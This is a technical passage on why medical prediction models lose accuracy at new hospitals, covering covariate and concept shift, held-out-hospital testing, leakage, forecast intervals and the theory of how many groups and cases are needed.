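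This happens because the source patients in the other ward are far from the borderline. If one of them had died with a laboratory score of 1, the best weight for the ward would have been zero. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) argues that real data are often like this. In two collections of images, the paper found that classifying more cases with the required margin takes larger weights, perhaps because larger samples contain more difficult cases. A model can therefore classify the few exceptions to a spurious correlation with only small weights on the reliable inputs, and use the spurious input to classify the majority. The paper calls this a geometric skew.

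Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a statistical skew, which can appear even when the widest-margin classifier ignores the ward. Suppose both inputs are always +1 or −1, and 90% of source patients are in the usual ward. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, starts by raising the ward's weight 0.8 times as fast as the laboratory score's, because 90% of patients raise it and 10% lower it. With the exponential loss they analyse, the ward's weight then levels off at about 1.1, while the laboratory score's weight grows with the logarithm of training time. Training until the ward's weight is one tenth of the laboratory score's takes about 240 times as long as training until it is one fifth, and developers normally stop well before that.

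To test whether statistical skew alone makes neural networks rely on an irrelevant feature, Nagarajan and colleagues built image datasets in which an added feature had no relation to the label. They then duplicated the images in which the feature matched the label until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't change the geometry of the data, so only the skew could have an effect. The networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the added feature.

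Medical inputs are rarely as reliable as this laboratory score. If the other inputs leave some uncertainty, the ward adds information at the source hospitals, so the most accurate predictor for those hospitals will use it.

One way to detect the problem is to change only the suspected input in some test cases and see whether the predictions change. Another is to compare accuracy between patients who fit the usual pattern and those who don't. Both methods require a specific input to test. Staff may suggest one, or it may be a feature that is unusually common in an OODSelect subset.

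Disagreement between models can also help explain why accuracy differs. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points and tested them on photographs from their original collection and three similar ones. Most of the loss in accuracy came from images on which the copies disagreed. These images often had odd colours or lacked the object's usual features. When the copies agreed on a wrong answer, the image often had a wrong label or a background typical of another class, such as a plane over the sea that was classified as a ship. A hospital can calculate disagreement without knowing outcomes, but agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is right.

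### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

Once the 21st hospital has some outcomes for its own patients, it can investigate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from a different mix of patients and how much from a different relation between inputs and outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a method for use when there are enough outcomes to test a model but too few to train one.

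Error rates for the same inputs are comparable only where both groups have patients. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared mix. If a kind of patient makes up a share p of the source data and q of the new group, its share of the shared mix is proportional to pq/(p + q). Take a model with these results:

| Patients | Source share | New share | Shared mix | Source error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
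| Direct admissions under 80 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| Direct admissions 80 or over | 40% | 40% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| Transfers | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 20% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.4% | 12% |

The total rise of 7.6 points splits as follows:

- **Harder mix, 0.6 points.** With the source error rates, moving from the source mix to the shared mix raises the error from 4.4% to 5%.
- **Changed relation, 3 points.** In the shared mix, replacing the source error rates with the new ones raises the error from 5% to 8%. This is the part due to concept shift.
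- **Unfamiliar patients, 4 points.** With the new error rates, moving from the shared mix to the new hospital's mix raises the error from 8% to 12%.

Real records have too many combinations of inputs for such a table. Instead, one trains a classifier on equal numbers of source and new patients to estimate the probability that a patient with given inputs comes from the new hospital. Each source patient is weighted by that probability, and each new patient by one minus the probability. The weighted average errors then replace the 5% and 8%.

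Cai and colleagues suggest a remedy for each part of the difference in accuracy. If the new group has a larger share of patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, developers can reweight the source data. If it includes patients unlike those in the source data, developers need outcomes for patients of that kind. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, they need either training data from the new group or an additional input that explains the change.

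Cai and colleagues tried this on models that predict employment from census data. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. A substantial part of the loss came from a difference in how employment related to the features the model used. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they added it and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test, the training data covered only people aged 25 or under, and the loss came mainly from people unlike those in the training data. Adding data from all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, reweighting was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

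The education example shows that the split between covariate shift and concept shift depends on which inputs the data contain. A change in the mix of an unrecorded input looks like concept shift in the recorded ones. It is also uncertain whether errors on unfamiliar patients should be attributed to covariate shift. If the model has an error of 20% on transferred patients, the reason may be that it wasn't trained on such patients, or that the same inputs carry a different risk for them than at the source hospitals. We can't tell which from records that include no transferred patients.

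Other methods try to identify the individual inputs responsible. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, divide both the covariate part and the concept part among variables without needing a causal diagram. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average the effect of each change over every possible order of the changes. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for a small set of inputs whose relation to the outcome has changed, and report that their method needs few cases from the new group.

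### Which kind of shift dominates in tables of data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method of Cai and colleagues to five datasets on people and traffic. In 87% of the 169 pairs of places or years where a model lost more than eight points of accuracy, concept shift accounted for over half of the loss (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The table shows seven examples. Its last column gives R² for the line relating models' source accuracy to their accuracy in the new group.

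| Source and new group | Outcome | Points lost | Due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
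| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income over $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues built the last example to produce covariate shift. Where concept shift dominated, source accuracy poorly predicted which model would do best in the new place, unlike in many of the image datasets Miller and colleagues studied.

Missing inputs are a plausible reason why concept shift is common in census data. People label a photograph by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of what determines the label, but a row of census data omits much of what determines a person's income. Hospital records also omit many causes of death, so concept shift may be common there too, although none of these datasets comes from hospitals. Differences between places also seem to matter more than differences between demographic groups. In several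 standard datasets, a model trained on the largest group by sex and race did almost as well on the smallest group as the best model for the smallest group.

For Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues used a small decision tree to find where the relation had changed most. The tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added a census question about English proficiency. The loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Adding the same question did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota, so an input that helps in one place may not help in another. Adding 250 Puerto Rican cases from the group the tree had identified also raised accuracy more than adding 250 random ones.

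*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised in 2025), a version of the same study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that concept shift is the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 shifts between places and warns that under concept shift the source data may reveal little about the new group. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), two leading methods for tabular data were more accurate under covariate shift than under concept shift, but the two kinds of shift were tested on different datasets, which may also have differed in difficulty.

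### Differences in measurement and labelling

Some gaps come from the way hospitals record their data. Suppose the 21st hospital's laboratory reports potassium 0.5 units higher than the others do for the same blood. The mix of inputs and the risk at each recorded value will both appear to shift, even if the patients are exactly alike. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the causes of concept shift. Here the remedy is to run the same samples through both laboratories and convert the readings, which is much cheaper than collecting outcomes to retrain the model.

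Wrongly recorded outcomes distort measured accuracy. If a model is actually wrong about 5% of patients, and a hospital records the wrong outcome for a random 10%, the measured error is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%. The extra nine points look like noise, and no model or additional input will remove them. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers often call noise that differs between demographic groups "label bias".

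Systematic mistakes in the labels are harder to notice. If a hospital misses deaths that happen after discharge, a model trained on its records can learn to predict survival for patients who go home to die, and a test against the same records will count those predictions as correct. Training on more records with the same mistake only makes the model better at reproducing it. Rolf and colleagues warn that choosing the best mix of groups in the training data doesn't help if the labels misrepresent some of them. To check for such mistakes, one person can review a random sample of cases from each hospital, using a single definition of the outcome and without seeing the model's predictions. The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model used a different definition of sepsis from the one used to develop the model, which is a reason to do this check before looking for more complicated causes.

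### From symptom to remedy

Several causes can be present at once, and the symptoms in the table are clues rather than proof.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Re-measuring or relabelling the same cases changes the gap | Different measurement or labelling | Convert readings, agree on one definition and correct the labels |
| The group's error is still falling as its training data grow | Variance | Collect more cases from the group |
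| The error has levelled off, but a more flexible model lowers it | Bias | Use the more flexible model |
| The error has levelled off for every model tried | Noise | Record further inputs, or don't use the predictor for this group |
| Predictions change with an input that should not matter, and errors are common where its usual association fails | Spurious correlation | Remove the input, or collect more exceptions to the association |
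| Error rates are the same for each kind of patient, but the new group has more of the difficult kinds | Covariate shift within familiar inputs | Reweight the source data and retrain |
| Errors are concentrated among patients who are rare or absent in the source data | Unfamiliar inputs | Collect outcomes for such patients, and exclude them until then |
| Patients with the same inputs have a higher error rate in the new group | Concept shift | Look for a missing input, or collect outcomes in the new group and retrain |

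## Testing on groups kept out of training

The 21st hospital can't measure a model's accuracy on its own patients until it has their outcomes, but the developers can imitate its situation with a held-out-group test. They train the model without one or more of the source hospitals, then test it on the hospitals they left out. If hospitals are random draws from one population, the results show how much accuracy varies across unfamiliar hospitals. The test can't establish that the 21st hospital belongs to that population.

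### The procedure

1. Decide what will be new when people use the model (a patient, a ward, a hospital), and make that the group.
2. Keep all the records of a group on the same side of the split.
3. Use only the training groups for every step that learns from data, including rescaling, filling in missing values, and choosing inputs, settings and alert thresholds.
4. Run the finished model on the held-out groups once.
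5. Report the result for each held-out group, along with the mean and the spread.

The third rule is the easiest to break. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct an example with random outcomes, so no model can beat 50% accuracy except by luck. Choosing the inputs using all the data, before splitting it, gives an apparent accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 51.7% when the inputs are chosen again within each training set.

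Choosing a model's settings requires a second split inside the training data, which should also be by group. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) predicted deaths from sepsis using the activity of 7,660 genes in 936 patients from four studies. They held out one study at a time and did all scaling, gene ranking and fitting on the other three. To choose how strongly one of their models should shrink its weights, they left out each of those three in turn. An inner split by patient would have favoured settings that suit studies already in the training data.

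A model must also be tested without any advantage it would lack at a new hospital. For example, *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) fits a separate adjustment for each training hospital. Estimating that adjustment requires outcomes from the hospital itself, so the test on 626 stays at 20 other hospitals leaves it out.

The mean depends on whether it is taken over individuals or groups. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for 9,000 patients at one large hospital and 80% accurate at nine small ones with 100 patients each. Its accuracy is 93.6% averaged over patients but 81.5% averaged over hospitals. The second figure is the expected accuracy at a hospital picked at random.

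After the test, developers usually retrain the model on all the groups. As Baygin and colleagues point out, retraining produces no new estimate of performance, so the results from the held-out groups remain the evidence for the final model.

### Random splits and splits by person

A random split of records can put the same person in both training and test data. In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, 30 people each supply 20 short recordings of brain activity. Splitting the recordings at random gives 97.0% accuracy, because the model can use patterns specific to people in its training data. Keeping all of each person's recordings on the same side of the split gives 71.0%, with accuracy for individual people ranging from 50% to 95%.

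Splitting data by person is the right test for a hospital that supplied training data and wants to use the model on its next patients. It is too easy a test for a hospital that supplied none, because the test patients' hospitals also appear in training. *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction* (Ju, Collas and colleagues, 2026) compared splitting by person with holding out a whole collection, using several methods to predict age from six collections of brain scans. When the collections were pooled and split by person, every method did far better than guessing the average age. Errors rose when a whole collection was held out, and the differences between methods narrowed. The table gives the best result any method achieved on each held-out collection.

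| Held-out collection | Lowest average error, years | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|
| ADNIDOD, older adults | 5.7 | −1.08 |
| OASIS-3, ageing and dementia | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| ADNI, ageing and dementia | 8.9 | −1.28 |
| Cam-CAN, healthy adults of all ages | 11.4 | 0.46 |
| COBRE, schizophrenia and controls | 15.2 | −1.21 |
| ABIDE, autism and controls | 33.9 | −20.30 |

The mean of the six errors is 13.5 years, but it is of little use for predicting the error on a seventh collection. The people in ABIDE were 17 years old on average, while those in the other collections were mostly adults, many of them old. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than assigning everyone the average age of that collection. This happened even in ADNIDOD, which had the lowest error, because its ages span a narrow range and any guess near the middle is nearly right. The results are also somewhat better than a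 developer could expect, since a developer would have to pick a method before seeing the held-out results.

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) tests a model of 30-day mortality on each of five hospitals in turn, leaving that hospital out of the development data, and measures how closely each outside patient resembles those data. The score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, which can be split exactly among subsets of patients. A hospital could then see whether the model does badly only on patients unlike those in the development data, or on similar patients too.

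### What 20 passes prove

Suppose the developers freeze a model, draw 20 further hospitals at random, and find at least 90% accuracy at every one. If a share p of all hospitals would fail this test, the chance of 20 passes in a row is

(1 − p)²⁰

This equals 5% when p is 13.9%. With 95% confidence, then, up to about 14% of hospitals could still fail. The same calculation for other numbers of hospitals gives:

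| Held-out hospitals, all passing | Share of hospitals that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure among the 20 raises the limit from 14% to 22%.

The calculation does not use the number of patients. Baygin and colleagues similarly point out that 10,000 images from three centres amount to three tests of whether a model works at a new centre. But the number of patients affects how often a hospital passes by chance. If the test uses 100 patients, a hospital where the true accuracy is 88% will pass a 90% threshold about a third of the time. The 14% is therefore a limit on the share of hospitals that would fail a test of the same size. A claim about true accuracy needs larger samples or a stricter threshold.

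If the next hospital is drawn in the same way as the other 20, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the lowest accuracy, so the chance that the next one does worse than all the others is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. This is lower than the 14% because it is an average over all the sets of 20 hospitals that the developers might have drawn, while the 14% allows for the possibility that they drew an easy set.

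Both figures depend on the random draw, so a small rural hospital can't use them if the 20 are research centres that volunteered.

### Leave-one-group-out tests 20 different models

Few developers can set aside 20 hospitals just for testing. In leave-one-group-out testing, a developer with data from 20 hospitals trains on 19, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each hospital has been used once for testing. The spread between centres reported for the cancer model Saga came from a test of this kind.

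Holding out each of 20 hospitals in turn produces 20 models, each trained on the other 19. A 21st hospital would receive a different model, trained on all 20. The average result on the held-out hospitals is a fair estimate of how well the training procedure works at a new hospital when 19 hospitals are used for training. It applies to the final model only if the choice of training hospitals makes little difference.

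The formula (1 − p)²⁰ no longer applies either, because the results are not independent. Any two models share 18 of their 19 training hospitals. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the procedure produces a good model from half of all possible collections of hospitals and a bad one from the other half. Twenty nearly identical collections will tend to produce all good models or all bad ones, so 20 passes may be little more informative than a few. For the same reason, Baygin and colleagues warn against treating the standard deviation across such tests as a margin of error.

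A developer with 40 hospitals could train a model on 20, freeze it, and test it on the other 20. This would support the 14% statement, but the model would probably be less accurate. With 20 hospitals or fewer, leave-one-group-out is usually the sensible choice, as long as nobody treats the passes as independent trials of the final model.

### Forecast intervals for the error in a new group

For a single new hospital, the spread in accuracy across held-out hospitals matters more than the mean, and testing at more hospitals does not shrink that spread. The earlier range of 84% to 96% for a new hospital's accuracy depends on accuracies being normally distributed across hospitals.

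Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, show how to calculate an interval for the next group without assuming a normal distribution. They assume that each group's distribution and sample size are independent draws from one population, and that the cases within a group are independent draws from that group's distribution. They assume nothing about how the groups differ or how the predictor works.

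Their transfer error is the average loss on a new group's sample for a model trained on r groups, picked at random from the n available. To forecast it, one goes through the following steps:

1. Train the model on every possible choice of r groups.
2. Test each of these models on every group that it was not trained on.
3. Pool all the errors and choose a level τ, such as 0.95.
4. Take the interval from the (1 − τ) quantile to the τ quantile of the pool.

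The new group's error then lies in the interval with probability at least

2τ (n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

and below the upper limit with probability at least τ(n − r)/(n + 1). These guarantees hold for any number of groups.

The case of 44 groups with one used for training shows why. There are 44 × 43 = 1,892 pairs of a training group and a test group, and with τ = 0.95 the upper limit is the 1,798th smallest of their errors. Adding the new group makes 45 groups and 1,980 pairs. Adding errors to a list can't raise its 1,798th smallest value, so at least 1,798 of the 1,980 errors are at or below the limit. Since the groups are exchangeable, the error we want to bound is equally likely to be any of the 1,980, so it is within the limit with probability at least 1,798/1,980, or 90.8%. Allowing for the same risk at the lower end reduces this to 81%.

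The guarantee weakens as r grows, because fewer groups remain for testing. With 20 hospitals and the largest observed error as the upper limit, the guaranteed probability is 90% for models trained on one hospital, 48% for models trained on ten, and under 5% for models trained on 19 (leave-one-group-out). The true probability may be much higher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A developer therefore gets a strong guarantee only for a model trained on few hospitals, although people would want to use one trained on many.

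Andrews and colleagues also relax the assumption that the new group comes from the same population as the others. Let ω be how many times more likely a given group's sample is in the new population than in the old one. If ω is known, one gives test groups with a high ω more weight in the pool. If ω always lies between 1/Γ and Γ, the weighted upper limit holds with probability at least

τ (n − r)/(n + Γ²)

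For 44 groups this is 85% when Γ is 2 and 77% when Γ is 3. Someone who knows Γ but not ω must also raise the limit to the highest value any allowed weights would give. For the 21st hospital, any value of Γ is hard to justify. If the source hospitals were recruited in a way that could never have included a rural one, no finite Γ is large enough.

### Choices between lotteries

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to experiments on risk. Each participant saw a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10, and stated the guaranteed amount they considered equally valuable. The data came from 44 groups of participants, and the task was to predict one group's stated amounts with a model fitted to another group.

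They compared economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods, a random forest and a kernel regression. One of the economic models was cumulative prospect theory, which uses four parameters to describe how people value gains and losses and distort probabilities. When the training and test data came from the same group, the machine-learning methods beat the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's.

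An ordinary test within each group would have led a user to choose the random forest, but prospect theory predicted new groups more reliably. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, the researchers divided each transfer error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. The 81% interval for this normalised error started at 1.02 for both methods, but extended to 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest.

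Flexibility alone does not seem to explain the random forest's poor transfer, since the researchers found a case where it did no harm. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in 30 countries. Of these, 29 valued the same 27 lotteries, and the other valued 23 of them. Among these 30 groups, the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. The normalised errors still differed a little, though less than in the full data.

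People in different countries may value the same lottery differently. This is concept shift, and it hurts economic and machine-learning models in much the same way. When the lotteries change too, the model has to extrapolate. Suppose the only training case is a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. A decision tree will predict $3 for every lottery, including one that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise. Expected utility theory, fitted to the same case, predicts about $10.80 for that lottery. In the actual data, the random forest did worst relative to prospect theory after training on groups whose lotteries all had the same prizes. Its error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's in those cases, compared with 1.4 times after training on other groups.

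This is good evidence that a model's structure can matter more than its accuracy on familiar groups, but it does not show that simple models always transfer better. The gap narrowed when the models trained on three groups. The intervals also rely on the 44 groups being independent draws, although 30 come from one paper. When the researchers treated each of the 14 papers as a group, the flexible methods again transferred worse, but the same formula guarantees only 65% coverage with 14 groups.

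When they tuned the flexible methods by cross-validation within the training group, the resulting settings gave worse predictions for other groups than the software's defaults did. The same could happen to anyone following the procedure above.

### When the site gives away the diagnosis

Some datasets can't support a held-out-group test. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) examined data from 133 people who walked along a pressure-sensitive walkway. The task was to identify which of them had Parkinson's disease, using 159 measurements of their gait.

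| Site | With Parkinson's | Without Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|
| JHOC | 49 | 0 |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 |

The researchers could not hold out each site in turn, because an AUC requires people with and without the disease, and two of the sites had only one of these groups. They split the data by person instead, and the gait model reached an AUC of 0.882, which does not look like a success when compared with the other results.

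| Test | Inputs | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All sites, split by person | Gait | 0.882 |
| All sites, split by person | Site only | 0.955 |
| All sites, split by person | Site, age and sex | 0.953 |
| All sites, split by person | Site, age, sex and gait | 0.950 |
| Within VA-Seattle | Gait | 0.668 (0.477–0.836) |
| Trained on the other two sites, tested at VA-Seattle | Gait | 0.576 (0.375–0.770) |

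A model given only the site where each person walked did better than the gait model, and adding gait to site, age and sex didn't help. The split by person kept test participants out of the training data, but every training set still contained JHOC patients and Bayview controls, so anything that distinguished the two sites would help on the test data. Age may be part of the explanation. The Bayview controls were 79 years old on average and the JHOC patients 66, so a model could score well by labelling people who walked like older adults as controls. In Seattle, where the patients were slightly older than the controls, the same rule would lead to errors.

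These results leave open whether gait is useful for diagnosing Parkinson's, because the Seattle intervals, from only 35 people, include both chance and respectable accuracy. Sifat and colleagues call the last test a stress test, since a model trained where site and diagnosis coincide can't learn to tell them apart. Adding more people from JHOC and Bayview in the same pattern wouldn't settle the question.

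A hospital can check for this problem before training by counting the outcomes at each site. It should then ask for the score of a model that predicts from the site alone, and separate results for each site that has both outcomes. The pattern will usually be less extreme among 20 hospitals, but large differences in their death rates can inflate a pooled score in the same way.

### Different patients, and a test site that helped choose the model

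*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used 7.5 million results from four American medical centres to predict whether an antibiotic would work against a patient's infection before the laboratory results arrived. The main models were trained on data from all four centres and had a median AUC of 0.77 for urine samples from inpatients. The data were split by patient, so this figure applies to new patients at those four centres and doesn't show how well the models would work at a new hospital.

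To test performance at new centres, the researchers trained separate models on Stanford's data alone and tested them at the other three centres. The results varied. The largest drop they show for inpatient urine samples was for vancomycin, whose AUC fell from 0.838 at Stanford to 0.738 at East Carolina University Health.

Comparing these models with the pooled ones does not show whether training on more centres helps a model transfer. At Mass General Brigham, the researchers tested the Stanford models on every eligible patient but the pooled models on only the patients kept out of training. The median test sizes were 18,869 and 3,729 cultures, so a difference in scores could come from a difference in patients. Mass General Brigham was also not a new site for the pooled models, because they had trained on other patients from there. A fair comparison would require training one model at Stanford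 and another at all three remaining centres, then testing both on the same patients at Mass General Brigham.

The researchers ran tests that left out each centre in turn, but kept only the results for Mass General Brigham. They also used average AUC at that site to choose among versions of the pooled model, which inflates the chosen version's score. If ten equally good versions had independent sampling errors of 0.01 in AUC, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.015 better than it is. The inflation here was probably small, since the reported versions differed by less than 0.01. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the version with tests that leave out each of the three training centres in turn, and using the fourth centre only for the final test.

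Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues disclose these problems and say that the comparison can't be used to estimate the gain from pooling. They also found that AUC was about 0.04 lower when they trained on earlier records and tested on later ones than when they randomly split patients from the same years. The 21st hospital will use its model on future patients, so the most relevant test would use records from a held-out hospital, all dated later than the training data.

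## How many groups and examples the theory requires

A held-out-group test requires an existing predictor, but a consortium planning a new one must decide beforehand how many hospitals to recruit and how many records to label at each. Theorists have worked out how these numbers grow with d, the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, and k, the number of source groups. The numbers also depend on whether the predictor must work only in the source groups, in new groups drawn at random, or in any new group at all. Most results leave out constants and logarithms, so they are better for comparing plans than for setting a budget.

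### Many known groups at once

Suppose the consortium lists in advance the groups it cares about, such as the 431 groups defined earlier by sex, age, ethnicity and route of admission. ERM can fit a large group at the expense of a small one. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, give an example with two groups. A straight boundary separates the outcomes almost perfectly in each group, but the two boundaries differ. If one group is much smaller, ERM can return the boundary that suits the larger group and predicts badly in the smaller one.

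The goal of multi-group learning is a single predictor whose error in every listed group is within ε of the lowest error that any member of the hypothesis class achieves in that group. The predictor may come from outside the class. If the groups don't overlap, each group can be given its own best predictor. But an 85-year-old woman belongs to several groups, and their best predictors may disagree about her. Rothblum and Yona explain that a suitable predictor still exists if performance is measured by the error rate, but may not exist if it is measured by the average of the false positive and false negative rates. They also prove that the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

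Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give a rate for each group separately. If n_g training cases come from group g, the predictor's error there exceeds the best in the class by at most a constant times

√( log(number of predictors × number of groups) / n_g )

With a million predictors in the class, the logarithm is 13.8 for one group and 19.9 for 431 groups, so each group needs about 44% more cases than if it were the only one.

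The method that achieves this rate combines predictors at random in a complicated way. Tosh and Hsu also offer a simpler algorithm, PREPEND, which builds a list of rules:

1. Start with the ERM predictor for everyone.
2. Search for a group in which some member of the class beats the current list by more than a set tolerance.
3. Add a rule to the front of the list that uses that member for that group.
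4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Each new rule lowers the overall training error by at least the tolerance times the group's share of the cases. If the tolerance is 5 points, every group has at least a tenth of the cases and the initial error is 10%, the list can have at most 20 rules. PREPEND is simpler than the random method but needs more data. If the smallest group's share is a, the required sample grows as 1/(ε³a²) for PREPEND and as 1/(ε²a) for the random method. With ε and a both at 0.05, the first expression is 400 times the second.

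The constants are large even for the better method. With 431 groups, a million predictors and a failure probability of 5%, the limit on a group's excess error is above 100% unless the group has about 170,000 cases. The formula also covers only groups within the training population, so it gives no guarantee for the 21st hospital. The recorded inputs must also be able to define the group, and Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer could exclude a group by deleting the inputs that identify it.

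### One predictor for k known hospitals

Multi-distribution learning starts from separate samples from k groups. The aim is to bring the highest error in any of them within ε of the lowest value that a single predictor in the class could achieve. Labelling enough records at every hospital to train a model there alone would take about dk/ε² cases in total. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that about

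(d + k) / ε²

are enough, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, reached nearly the same rate at the same time. For d = 50 and k = 20, d + k is 70 and dk is 1,000.

The saving is possible because records from all the hospitals can help to rule out bad predictors, which is the part that costs d. Checking one given predictor at one hospital takes about 1/ε² cases however flexible the class is. The algorithm works in rounds:

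1. Give every hospital the same weight.
2. Find the predictor with the lowest error on the weighted mix of records.
3. Test it on a few fresh cases from each hospital, and raise the weights of the hospitals where it does badly.
4. Draw more training records when a hospital's weight has at least doubled since the last draw, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, predict for each new patient with one of the predictors from these rounds, picked at random.

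Hospitals may find two of these steps awkward. The consortium has to choose where to label next based on the results so far, instead of fixing each hospital's quota at the start. Step 5 also involves a random choice, so two identical patients can receive different predictions. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the result must be a single predictor from the class, the number of cases needed in the worst case is again about dk/ε². A majority vote among the predictors is not random, but its error can be twice their average error, since the vote is wrong whenever half of them are.

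The algorithm's constants are too large for it to be used as published. With d = 50, k = 20, and ε = δ = 0.05, its first step would draw about 15 trillion cases.

Noisy outcomes can remove most of the saving. Suppose one predictor in the class is the best possible at every hospital, and for any input it is wrong at most a quarter of the time. Learning a single group then takes about d/ε cases, fewer than the usual d/ε². With no noise at all, k groups take (d + k)/ε. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, asked whether k noisy groups are nearly as cheap, and proved that they can require

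d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

even if each hospital may have its own predictor. With d = 50, k = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is about 100,000 cases, no fewer than training separately at every hospital. Without noise it would be 7,000. The extra cost comes from checking that a predictor is good enough at each hospital. To distinguish an error of 25% from one of 26%, one needs on the order of 10,000 cases, unless it is cheaper to learn the best predictor there from scratch.

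### New groups drawn at random

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork and colleagues ask how many randomly drawn source groups are needed to find a predictor whose error exceeds a threshold τ in only a small share of the population's groups. They assume that some single predictor has error below τ, by a margin, in every group.

The number of groups and examples required depends on how far a predictor's success in one group can vary independently of its success in others. With an error threshold of 30% and a margin α of 5 percentage points, a predictor passes a group if its error there is below 25% and fails it if its error is above 30%. The class of predictors shatters a set of groups if, for every way of dividing the set in two, the class contains a predictor that passes every group in one part and fails every group in the other. The domain shattering dimension,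 G, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is like the VC dimension, with groups in place of cases and pass or fail in place of yes or no.

For example, to shatter two hospitals, a class must contain a predictor that passes both, one that passes only hospital A, one that passes only hospital B, and one that fails both. If every predictor that passes one hospital has an error of at most 30% at all the others, the class can't shatter any pair, so G is at most 1.

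The training method, a min-max rule, measures each predictor's error in every source group and chooses the predictor whose highest error is lowest. ERM can choose badly here, however many groups it is trained on. Suppose the class has only two predictors: a steady one with an error of 30% in every group, and an uneven one with an error of 0% in half the groups and 50% in the rest. If the groups are of equal size, the uneven predictor's pooled error is 25%, so ERM chooses it, even though it does no better than a coin toss in half of all new groups. The min-max rule chooses the steady predictor. The uneven predictor would be the better choice if only the total number of errors across all hospitals mattered, so the training rule should depend on the claim the hospital needs.

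Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the min-max predictor's error exceeds τ in a share of the population's groups no larger than a constant times

(G log²k + log(1/δ)) / k

The earlier calculation for 20 passes in a row is enough for one predictor fixed in advance, but training uses the groups to select one predictor from many. G limits how many patterns of passes and failures the class of predictors can produce on k groups, and the proof adds up the risk over those patterns.

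This extra freedom makes the guarantee much weaker than one from a test. Even with G = 1 and a constant of 1, the formula gives 60% for 20 hospitals, and reaching 5% takes about 1,000. To support the same 5% claim with a test, a finished predictor only has to pass at 59 randomly drawn held-out hospitals. A consortium with 100 hospitals would therefore get a stronger guarantee by training on some and testing on the others than by applying the theorem to all 100.

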